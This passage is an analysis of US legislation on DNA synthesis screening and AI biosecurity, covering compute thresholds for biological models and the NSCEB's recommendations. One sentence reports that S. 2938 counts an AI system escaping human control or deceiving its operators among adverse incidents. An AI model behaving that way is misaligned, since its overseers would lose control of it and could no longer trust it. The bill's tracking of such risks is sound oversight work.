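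Two of NIST's tasks under the bill directly concern such designs: developing guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is a sequence of concern, and researching and prototyping "sequence-to-function models", which predict what a molecule does from its sequence. These models are closely related to biological design tools, some of which already make such predictions. S. 3741 therefore treats biological AI models as a possible aid to screening and places no restrictions on them.

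However, the bill requires suppliers to have protocols only for sequences of concern "included in the list", not to look for dangerous sequences missing from it. The Commerce Department could quickly add new sequences on a provisional basis, partly by using software that scans the scientific literature. That would help with a published design but not with one that exists only on the start-up's computer. The department could also define entries on the list by protein family or predicted function, which NIST's work seems intended to make possible. How well the bill covered AI-designed sequences would depend largely on how the department wrote the list.

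Even if the list did not cover the start-up's sequence, the supplier would still have to verify the start-up's identity and legitimacy, unless the sequence fell under an exemption for "clearly non-hazardous" products. A supplier that skipped this check could face a lawsuit. If it did the check properly and found nothing wrong, it could lawfully ship the DNA, provided neither the list nor the department's rules covered the new protein.

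A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. Its official title says it is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative says each bill has strengths of its own and urges sponsors and committee leaders to combine them. It wants the combined bill to have NIST test screening systems against a range of sequences, including ones designed by AI. Its proposed target for enactment is early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

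### Support from industry and AI companies

Leading DNA suppliers, organized since 2009 in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have a commercial reason to want a legal minimum for screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that a voluntary system favours competitors that save money by not screening. A mandate would remove that advantage. Franz adds that it would also apply to Chinese companies that want to sell in the United States and might lead them to adopt American standards.

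AI executives joined the suppliers in signing an open letter of 4 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, whose companies Fortune described as fierce competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Emily Leproust, who heads the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, also signed, as did Sandbrink and Inglesby. An NSCEB newsletter that week counted 69 signatories.

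The signatories asked Congress to act that session and suggested that states consider their own requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Their argument about AI mainly concerned knowledge. They wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and that the barriers to obtaining biological weapons could erode. This is closer to Sandbrink's concern about chatbots than to the concern about design tools. They also called the evidence on present-day risks "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

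It was easy for the AI companies to support a mandate because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' own support is stronger evidence that the industry could accept one, although most of the companies that signed already screen orders or sell related services.

### Cost and regulatory capture

Large suppliers might use their influence over the rules to burden smaller rivals, which is known as regulatory capture. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) list it among the main challenges for screening policy in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, arguing in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards would make capture less likely. Who is right probably depends on how much the required checks cost a small company.

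Comparing sequences with a list is cheap. The Institute for Progress, in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), points to free software for this step and concludes that no supplier can credibly call it too expensive. Checking customers costs more because someone may have to review their publications, institution and any sanctions against them. The same report cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy. S. 3741 would reduce the burden further by allowing faster review for established institutions and offering suppliers technical help with ambiguous results.

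These figures don't show what it would cost to screen for AI-designed sequences. If software flags an order for what the sequence might do rather than for matching a known threat, an expert may have to decide whether the warning is real. Suppliers faced a similar problem around 2009, when falling DNA prices left them little margin to pay for human analysis, according to Epstein and colleagues. Two large manufacturers proposed a faster, fully automated check against a preselected list that they would keep updating, but they withdrew the proposal within months after critics called it less effective.

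### How much of the market a law must reach

A mandate would do little if customers could easily find a supplier that does not screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The Institute for Progress modelled how an attacker would choose among suppliers and found that screening brings little benefit until more than about half of suppliers do it. It set a target of 80%. That target is a share of suppliers, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate for orders. A few large companies could screen most of the world's orders while many small ones screened nothing, and an attacker would need only one supplier that doesn't screen.

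American law can cover only part of that market. By the institute's count, about a quarter of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States and a third are in China. S. 3741 would cover foreign companies' sales to American customers but not American companies' shipments abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover those shipments too. It also wants a law to cover private buyers. The White House's November 2026 screening policy leaves them out because it applies only to recipients of federal research funding.

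The institute gives these gaps priority over AI-designed sequences. Its staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. As long as that is possible, an attacker does not need AI to evade screening. On this view, the voluntary status of the guidance in S. 2356 was a more serious weakness than the lack of any mention of AI in the 2023 bills.

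The argument weakens as more suppliers screen, because attackers would then have more reason to disguise their orders. The signatories of the June letter wanted suppliers to record every order and its sequence so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. S. 2356 included record-keeping among its voluntary recommendations. S. 3741 would have auditors review past orders, but it does not expressly require suppliers to keep the sequences they ship or set a retention period.

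## Did the bills on the most powerful AI models reach models built for biology?

In 2024 and 2025, senators introduced two bills that, unlike those described so far, would have regulated AI developers, with fines on the order of $1 million a day. Both covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The earlier bill listed models designed for biology as a separate category, but this had little practical effect, because even a large genome model such as Evo 2 was trained with only about one forty-fifth of that amount. A third bill, on AI testing, had no compute threshold and singled out models trained on biological sequences, but it placed no duties on their developers.

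### The Romney framework

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island) and Angus King (independent, Maine) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a plan for regulating "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. According to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the plan applied only to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or "intended to be used for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity, or nuclear development".

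The second condition put design tools in a separate category from chatbots, but a design tool would still have had to meet the first condition, and in April 2024 none did. The senators' release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the covered models as "still yet to be developed".

A developer would have notified a regulator before training a frontier model, built in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, and obtained a license before release. The license would have come in tiers. A low-risk model could go out as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. That would have suited biology quite well, since a model that is too risky to publish may still be useful to known researchers. The senators did not choose a regulator. They offered four options, including the Commerce Department, the Energy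 Department and an entirely new agency, and asked for comments by 17 May. (AGORA lists the framework as enacted, but it was only a proposal and never had legal force.)

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators and Maggie Hassan (D-NH) turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, and introduced it on 19 December 2024. They chose the Commerce Department for oversight, and it would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but widened the biology category from models intended for bioengineering to any designed for outputs "relating to biology".

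Developers of covered models would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it do harm) and for protecting the model from theft. Before release, they would have had to run an evaluation designed by the new office and submit the results. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" biological or other listed risks. Violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model up to ten years in prison.

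The review was weaker than a license because a developer needed no approval and could release the model unless the office prohibited it. The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for the review to finish, although the Commerce Department could probably have required this by regulation. The gap would have mattered most for open-source models, which nobody can recall after release.

The definition was also flawed because it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", even though the bill was about testing models before their release. A court would probably have read it to include models that a developer was about to release.

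The evaluation itself could have worked for design tools, because it had to be able to assess the types of data used in training and the office had to employ biotechnology experts. It would have measured a model's risk against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". That person could still use any model below the threshold, so the baseline would have risen as small, open-source design tools improved, and a covered model would have seemed to add less danger.

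A university laboratory that put a protein design model online would have had no duties under the bill, because the model would have been far below the compute threshold. The model would have fitted the biology category, and the university would not have been exempt, since the bill applied to any individual or entity. The Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could have made them. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended.

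### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text does not mention biology or chatbots.

For biological models, though, S. 2938's coverage is practically the same as that of S. 5616. Both bills would cover a genome model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. S. 5616 needed a biology category only because it would otherwise have been limited to general-purpose models. To cover more biological models than S. 2938 does, it would also have needed a lower threshold for them.

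S. 2938 would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Anyone who failed to take part, or released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a model would not have to pass the tests. The department would report the results to the developer and recommend rules to Congress. It would have no express power to block a dangerous model whose developer had cooperated.

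The department could also run the program with little attention to biology. The bill directs it to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as an AI system escaping human control, deceiving its operators or threatening critical infrastructure. The item closest to biological weapons is "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government. That would cover a hostile state using a design tool to improve a pathogen, but testers could study weaponization by looking only at cyberattacks. A laboratory accident involving an AI-designed virus would probably not count.

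The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Lowering the threshold for biological models would therefore be about as hard as passing a new law. LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site, lists no action on S. 2938 after the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

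Two days after Romney's group published its framework, Maria Cantwell (D-WA), Todd Young (R-IN) and several colleagues introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, S. 4178. The bill would have established an AI Safety Institute in law within NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST and the Energy Department would also have run testbeds where officials, companies and researchers could test AI systems.

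The agencies running the testbeds would have had to "take under consideration" whether their tests applied to AI systems "trained using primarily biological sequence data". That wording matches the 2023 executive order, but the bill set no minimum amount of compute. It could therefore have covered a small university protein model trained on sequences, though perhaps not one trained mainly on protein structures.

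The Senate Commerce Committee voted to approve the bill on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan, and formally reported an amended version that December. The amendment narrowed the clause to sequence data that could make an AI system better at helping to create a pandemic or a biological weapon, so a model trained on crop genes would probably no longer have counted. Both versions also refer to AI systems "used for gene synthesis". The drafters probably meant models that design DNA for someone to synthesize, since AI models only design sequences and other machines make the DNA.

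Of anything in the three bills, this clause comes closest to dealing with ordinary design tools, but it requires very little. The agencies could have considered whether their tests applied to biological models and decided that they did not. Developers could have ignored the testbeds, because taking part was voluntary and the bill required nobody to disclose information. The bill also created no penalties and gave NIST no new enforcement power.

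S. 4178 lapsed with the 118th Congress. Young, Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn (R-TN) and John Hickenlooper (D-CO) reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, with the amended clause on biological sequence data unchanged. The institute is now the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The bill adds two functions that concern biology. The center would examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop biological and other threats, and develop best practices on the minimum quality of biological and other scientific data used to train AI models. Better data could make design tools more capable, so the second function may work against the first.

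S. 3952 also includes a voluntary testing program for foundation models, which it defines as models trained on "broad data" and adaptable to many tasks. The bill gives examples of models for text, images, audio, video and software code but none for DNA or proteins, so the program would probably focus on chatbots and similar products.

The advocacy site Modern Action lists the bill as still in committee, and the bill's latest recorded action is an order for a corrected printing. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited the bill as an example of legislation Congress could consider to guard against the use of AI to develop biological threats.

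### How much compute do biological models use?

A model's training compute is roughly 6 × its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (units of data) it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The larger version of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across all forms of life, has 40 billion parameters. Its developers used more than 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. That gives:

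6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A model the size of Evo 2 would have needed more than 400 trillion letters of DNA to reach 10²⁶ operations in training. S. 5616 would have required owners to report data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at that theoretical maximum, such a center could train Evo 2 in about six hours but would need nearly 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

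Protein models can be much smaller. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts protein structures, has 130 million parameters. Its training took four weeks on eight chips, used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations and cost about $10,000, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange and colleagues, 2023). The threshold in the two Senate bills is about 270,000 times that number of operations.

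The research group Epoch AI distinguishes specialized protein models such as AlphaFold from protein language models, which train on protein sequences much as chatbots train on text. The top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialized ones. A protein language model with 100 billion parameters, which would be very large for the field, would pass 10²³ operations after training on about 170 billion tokens, but would need about 170 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶.

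The 10²³ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which set one reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for any model and another at 10²³ for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Evo 2's training used about 22 times the lower threshold. RoseTTAFold's used about 1/270 of it, and its training data might not count as sequence data anyway. At RoseTTAFold's 2023 price per operation, training a model with 10²³ operations would have cost about $2.7 million, so the lower threshold would have covered well-funded projects but not most university laboratories.

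The framework from Romney's group applies the order's threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁶, to biological models. It cites the order as the source of that figure but leaves out the 10²³ figure, which is in the same sentence of the order. The senators may have wanted to spare small developers, since S. 5616 warned against requirements that would "bar new entrants".

But the order required much less of developers than S. 5616 did. They only had to report on cybersecurity, red-teaming and other risk management, as Epoch AI explains in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Even with the lower threshold, the requirement might not have applied to Evo 2, because only companies had to report and a non-profit research institute led the work on that model.

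### Is compute a good test for biological models?

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and regulators can measure compute more easily than most other things that go into a model. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives these reasons for using a compute threshold as a first filter, to pick out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. S. 5616 used its threshold this way, since passing it led to an evaluation and not directly to a ban.

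Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support using training compute as a filter for general-purpose models but are unsure whether it makes sense in biology. Researchers know less about how the abilities of biological tools grow with compute. These tools also need roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers.

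Moulange and colleagues are more skeptical and consider compute controls impractical for most design tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* similarly warns that policies written for chatbots, such as reporting rules for very high-compute models, may do little about biological tools.

Some evidence suggests that size is a poor guide to a model's abilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* describes a study in which specialized DNA models were better than general-purpose ones at predicting how active a gene is and at identifying mutations that change its activity. Developers can also adapt an existing model cheaply by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI found that developers had made 253 of 1,196 recent models this way. A law would have to specify whether the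 compute used for the original model counts toward the threshold. Counting it could bring many small laboratories under the law because they adapted the same large model, while excluding it could let a laboratory make a large model more dangerous without coming near the threshold.

A defender of thresholds could reply that none of this shows small models to be dangerous. Predicting gene activity is very different from designing a pathogen, and fine-tuning might let the general-purpose DNA models catch up. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* lists as an open question how much training data biological models will need before qualitatively new capabilities emerge. If the worst capabilities appear only in very large models, a threshold would catch the models that have them. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold of 10²³ but a weak one for 10²⁶, which would miss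 even Evo 2.

A separate threshold for biology can also be easy to avoid. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that developers can manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data. For example, Evo 2's developers could have added 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text to its 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The data would no longer have been "primarily" biological, so the 10²³ threshold would arguably not have applied. Training would have taken about twice as many operations, roughly 4.6 × 10²⁴, still far below 10²⁶. Counting only the operations used to train on biological data would close this loophole.

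Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that better data and more efficient methods let developers achieve the same capability with less compute. A law fixed at 10²⁶ operations could therefore cover more and more general-purpose models while capable biological models stayed below the threshold.

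Another option is to regulate models based on their training data, regardless of how much compute they used. In 2024 Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and several co-authors called on governments to evaluate models trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data before release, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. The sensitive-data criterion could cover a small model trained on, for example, data about what makes viruses more transmissible. Regulators would need to agree on which data are sensitive, but they would not have to treat every protein model as a threat.

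Axios also reported that Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, objected to governments regulating the models before researchers understand their capabilities. The testbeds in S. 3952 could help build that understanding if the agencies chose to test biological models and developers volunteered them.

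## What did the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommend?

In its April 2025 final report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) asked Congress for a single body to oversee biosecurity and enforce synthesis screening, and for a national data service that would make biological AI models easier to train. It recommended no rules for developers of chatbots or biological design tools, although its staff had compared the risks of the two in January 2024 in more detail than any of the bills did.

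### Mandate, members and timetable

Congress created the commission in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 as an independent body within the legislative branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the law required the commission to review advances in emerging biotechnology "and associated technologies", and to consider what investments were needed for national security. The commission also studied AI and competition with China.

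The Congressional Research Service says the commission had 12 members, but the commission's final report lists 11. Four were sitting members of Congress: Senators Todd Young (R-IN), the chair, and Alex Padilla (D-CA), and Representatives Stephanie Bice (R-OK) and Ro Khanna (D-CA). The others came from industry, universities, defence and intelligence. They included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the vice chair, Michelle Rozo of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that supports national security agencies. The commission had no power to make rules, but its congressional members could introduce its recommendations as bills.

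The commissioners and their staff worked on the report from April 2023 to February 2025 and interviewed more than 1,800 people. They released an interim report in December 2023 and a series of staff papers on AI in January 2024. The final report was due in December 2024 but came out on 8 April 2025. By law, the commission was to dissolve 18 months later, in October 2026, and it planned to spend that time helping to turn its recommendations into legislation.

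### How the staff papers compared the two kinds of model

In the first paper, NSCEB staff distinguished the two kinds of model by their inputs, their outputs and the skill their users need. They counted any AI model as a biological design tool if it works with biological data, such as genetic sequences, microscope images or three-dimensional structures, and produces predictions or simulations. The staff adapted the comparison from an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

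The staff's description works as an introduction but would make a poor legal definition. Because it includes microscope images, a model that only counts cells in a photograph would qualify as a biological design tool.

The third paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), dealt with misuse. (AIxBio is the commission's shorthand for the use of AI in biotechnology.) The staff advised policymakers to consider the type of tool, the user's skill and the user's intent. They combined the type of tool and the user's skill in a table, which amounts to this:

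| | Chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Amateur** | Can gather information and summarize what is known about pathogens, including known ways to develop and spread them. The risk is that novices wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon. | Probably unusable without deep knowledge of biology and computer science. No current concern. |
| **Expert** | Can gather information, help with failing experiments and suggest ideas, including for developing or spreading new pathogens or toxins. No current concern. | Can save time by suggesting experiments that are more likely to work. Could also design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection. There is a small chance of harmful properties that nobody intended. |

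The staff therefore saw a serious risk in only one of the four combinations, an expert with a design tool. Oddly, they wrote that experts with chatbots posed no risk of current concern, even though they had listed help with ideas for spreading new pathogens as an advantage, presumably to the user.

The table does not include intent. The staff acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, and their discussion of it was mostly about accidents. For example, a well-meaning researcher who relied on a model trained on incomplete data could make something more harmful than planned. A law that applied only to malicious users would not cover such cases.

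### How the judgement about chatbots has aged

The staff concluded that chatbots did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because chatbots offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not provide the hands-on training that laboratory work requires. A chatbot might quickly find a mutation that helps a virus spread, for example, but the mutation would already be in published papers, and putting it into a virus is complicated.

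The point about published information was weak even in 2024. Someone who doesn't know what to look for can fail to find information even when it is public, as Sandbrink's account of Aum Shinrikyo suggests. The staff themselves wrote that a chatbot's ability to collect and explain information could help a bad actor.

The point about laboratory work was stronger, but it has weakened. In an open letter on synthesis screening that an NSCEB newsletter publicized in June 2026, AI executives and others wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. The staff had thought chatbots could not give this kind of help beyond what was online, though answering questions is still different from hands-on training. The staff's conclusion about chatbots may have been right for January 2024, but their reasons for it don't apply well to the models of 2026.

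The staff's view that amateurs could not use design tools has held up less well. They foresaw that a chatbot might operate the tools on the user's behalf, but called this "still far from a reality". They knew, however, of a company that had announced a chatbot for controlling a suite of design tools, which only its own employees could use. By 2026, the best language model that Cai and colleagues tested could operate design tools for a protein design task. Lack of expertise no longer keeps amateurs from using the tools, though this result does not show that an amateur could design a pathogen.

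The staff acknowledged that few studies had measured the risk from any particular model. They also noted that although researchers had generated potentially dangerous sequences on computers, nobody had shown that those sequences could be used to make a harmful agent.

### The staff's policy options

NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the fourth paper, contains 11 options. Seven are meant to promote innovation, for example by giving biologists more computing power or access to "cloud labs" (laboratories that researchers control remotely). Two would have the government assess future risks and compare American capabilities with those of rival countries. The other two concern the oversight of AI models.

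One of the commission's recommendations was that Congress authorize NIST, the federal standards agency, to set up an independent group to assess models for biological risks. NIST would consult the intelligence agencies, and the group would include people who understood both biology and computer science. Its assessments would be "flexible", meaning they would vary with the type of model and the risk. For example, the group could test whether a chatbot helps novices or whether a design tool produces sequences that evade screening. It would also have to work quickly to avoid delaying innovation.

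Of the 11 options, this one relied most on the distinction between the two kinds of model. The staff didn't say which developers, if any, would have to submit their models, or what would happen if the group found a model dangerous.

The other option was guidance on publishing the code of models that people could use to cause harm. Federal agencies would bring together AI developers and scientific journals to write the guidance, and the same group could recommend safeguards for publicly available models. The guidance would have been particularly relevant to design tools, since university researchers often publish their code, but it would not have bound the researchers or the journals.

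None of these papers stated the commission's official position. Staff wrote them with input from the commissioners. The papers on definitions and risks carry a notice that their contents do not necessarily represent positions the commission had adopted, and the notice on the policy paper describes its options as ideas that the commission "is considering".

### What outside biosecurity groups wanted added

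Four organizations sent the commission a joint response on 9 April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Their *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) supported most of the staff's ideas. It strongly agreed with the proposals for independent risk assessments and guidance on publishing code, and it praised the commission for making protection against misuse one of its three main themes.

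Hopkins and colleagues' main criticism was that the commission gave too little attention to AI models themselves. The commission's interim report discussed monitoring wastewater for outbreaks and screening DNA orders. Hopkins and colleagues considered both essential, but they also wanted the government to act before anyone turned a digital design into a physical one.

They asked for three safeguards that the staff had left out, and for education, training and immigration measures to supply more experts in AI and biotechnology. Inglesby, one of the co-authors, had already proposed two of the safeguards to the Senate in 2023: mandatory testing of risky models, with audits by a federal agency, and mandatory synthesis screening. They also said it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit models, or to act if it found a dangerous one.

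The remaining safeguard was specific to design tools. Many developers let anyone download their tools, and the academic scientists who often build them consider open sharing an important norm. Hopkins and colleagues wanted funders, developers and distributors to reconsider that norm for tools that could greatly increase the most serious risks, but did not propose a legal ban on releasing them.

They also found problems with some of the options they supported. They argued that guidance on publication would come too late, because researchers would already have shared a dangerous model with collaborators, and that journals do not want to decide what is too dangerous to print. The government, they said, should review risky projects before funding them. They also argued that cloud labs would reduce the skill needed to run experiments, so operators should first have ways to verify samples, log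 experiments and check customers. Finally, they objected to basing AI oversight mainly on comparisons with rival countries.

One likely objection to these proposals is that they would slow ordinary research. To address this, they concentrate on the two dangers that Inglesby stressed to the Senate: the return of extinct or laboratory-only viruses and the creation of new agents that could start a pandemic. The vast majority of work with AI in biology was expected to continue unobstructed.

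### The final report's case against moratoria and lists

In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), NSCEB unanimously made 49 recommendations and asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years. About $1.2 billion of that would go through the Defense Department's budget, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The report is mainly about competition with China, which the commission believed was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology. According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), the commission treated biotechnology as a zero-sum game.

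In Section 4.4, on protecting against the harms of biotechnology, the commissioners criticized two of the government's usual methods, moratoria and lists. They described a moratorium as a "stop-work order on innovation" that people resort to when research gets ahead of the rules. Early genetic engineers paused their own work, and many technology leaders called for a pause on large AI experiments after the release of ChatGPT. The commissioners argued that unexpected pauses make innovators lose time, money and public trust.

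The commission thought lists work best when scientists already know how dangerous an organism or experiment is. Its main example was the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. It thought lists work less well for new or poorly understood risks. The same weakness could let a new AI-designed sequence through synthesis screening.

The commissioners also criticized policymaking as slow and scattered. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on synthesis screening, and responsibility for screening was spread across the health department, the FBI and the White House. Many of the agencies involved saw biosecurity as peripheral to their main work.

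The commission mentions AI-designed molecules only in passing. The commissioners wrote that policies built around controlling access to pathogens must change as researchers develop new capabilities, such as gene editors, gene synthesis and "AI-powered protein design". They did not explain what problem protein design causes. Their staff had been more specific in 2024, when they warned that an expert could use a design tool to develop DNA that gets past screening.

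### One body to oversee biosecurity

Section 4.4 makes one recommendation, 4.4a, that Congress direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology. The wording is vague, but the commissioners offered "one solution", a new body that they thought belonged in the Commerce Department. They budgeted $1.04 billion over five years for the recommendation, about 7% of the $15 billion.

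The new body would take over policies that several agencies now run. It would immediately modernize the Select Agent Program and enforce synthesis screening, and would license laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It would also look for new risks, partly by testing equipment and "advanced tools" and by setting up a system for companies and scientists to report problems without being blamed. Its research budget could pay for machine learning to assess how concerning a new sequence is.

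These powers would bind DNA suppliers and high-containment laboratories. The body could perhaps test a biological design tool as an "advanced tool", but the commissioners did not propose requiring developers to submit their models or follow its advice. They also left out much of what a screening law would need, such as which suppliers it would cover, what those suppliers must screen for and how the government would punish violations.

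A diagram in the report shows existing policies and activities that the new approach would bring together. The only one concerned with AI models is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had rescinded 11 weeks before the report came out.

The commissioners chose the Commerce Department because of its experience with technical standards, its attention to security and its "culture of promoting innovation". But a department that promotes an industry may be reluctant to regulate it strictly. The commissioners would probably reply that in 20 years the present overseers have neither reliably prevented harm nor avoided stifling research.

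The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) supports the idea. In *Risky Business*, NTI called for a dedicated agency to take over responsibilities now spread across the government. In later recommendations, NTI (2025) said the agency should be independent and should work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on AI-related biosecurity problems. The agency would then have a partner that specializes in AI, but it would still have no authority over developers.

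### More data for biological models

Recommendation 4.1a would help developers of design tools. Congress would authorize the Energy Department to create a Web of Biological Data, where researchers could find high-quality data from many sources in compatible formats. Agencies and laboratories now organize their data differently, and a researcher may spend months combining datasets to answer one question. A national laboratory would manage the service for the first two years and work with NIST to test it. The service would then start connecting to all existing biological data from federally funded sources. The commission proposed a budget of $700 million over five years for the service.

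Three related recommendations would fund data standards, the sequencing of organisms on public lands, and cloud labs. Together with the recommendation they relate to, they would cost $2.025 billion, nearly twice the budget for the biosecurity body.

Better data could make design tools both more useful for medicine and more dangerous. The National Academies had said that a shortage of data on viral traits such as transmissibility was one limit on what the tools could design. The commission's largest single request, $5 billion for research to make biology "predictably engineerable", includes work on how an organism's genes determine its physical characteristics. General progress in this area would probably also make it easier to predict how transmissible a virus is from its genes, though the commission did not propose research on making viruses more transmissible.

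The commissioners wanted the Web of Biological Data to have security and access controls from the start, matched to the sensitivity of the data. Their examples of sensitive data mostly concerned privacy and commercial secrets: medical records, human genomes, manufacturing conditions and farm yields. In a separate recommendation on keeping data from China, they defined "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group. By that definition, data on what makes a virus more transmissible would not be sensitive. A year earlier, Hopkins and colleagues had asked the commission to control access to new datasets of that kind.

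The managers of the service could still restrict such data. The commissioners wrote that their list of data types was not exhaustive and that data on the functions of a biological system deserve "special consideration". A single point of access might make restrictions easier to apply than they are now, when researchers can download most non-human data from open databases, but data that people have already downloaded would remain in circulation. The commissioners also missed a chance to connect their two proposals, because they did not include the Web of Biological Data among the offices and programs they named as possible partners for the new biosecurity body.

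### Did the distinction fade?

In their 2024 papers, the commission's staff used the difference between chatbots and biological design tools to sort risks. In the 2025 final report, the commissioners used it to explain why the country needs more biological data. Section 4.1 of the report contrasts chatbots, which developers train on text from the internet, with "biological design tools and scientific language models", which they train on biological data. The commissioners did not use the distinction in section 4.4, where they discussed risks.

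The report also uses terms less consistently. Its glossary defines protein design, gene synthesis screening and cloud labs, but not large language models or biological design tools. An appendix on research goals refers to "Bio-AI tools" that can help design proteins, viral vectors and "other biological agents", and separately to language models trained on DNA or protein sequences. A language model trained on DNA would be a biological design tool under the staff's 2024 definition. Anyone drafting a bill from the report would have to choose a term and define it themselves.

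The distinction had little influence on policy even in January 2024. The staff's paper on policy options mentioned biological design tools only as a field in which companies hoped for a breakthrough like ChatGPT. The proposal for flexible risk assessments referred to the "type of AI model" but did not specify how the assessments should differ.

The commissioners left out both of the staff's options for overseeing AI models, which were model assessments under NIST and guidance on publishing code. Their 49 recommendations did include the staff's options on cloud labs, better data and comparisons with rival countries. Of the three safeguards that Hopkins and colleagues had found missing, the commissioners took up only the enforcement of synthesis screening, leaving out mandatory model testing and managed access to design tools. They also recommended more biotechnology education and new green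 cards for foreign experts, much as Hopkins and colleagues had asked.

Part of the explanation may be that the staff papers were short and dealt only with AI, while the final report covered all of biotechnology and needed every commissioner's agreement. The commissioners may also have thought that synthesis screening made the distinction unnecessary, because it applies whichever model produced a sequence. That is a reasonable argument for screening but a weaker one for leaving out model testing, since the staff had warned that design tools might defeat screening.

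### Bills based on the recommendations

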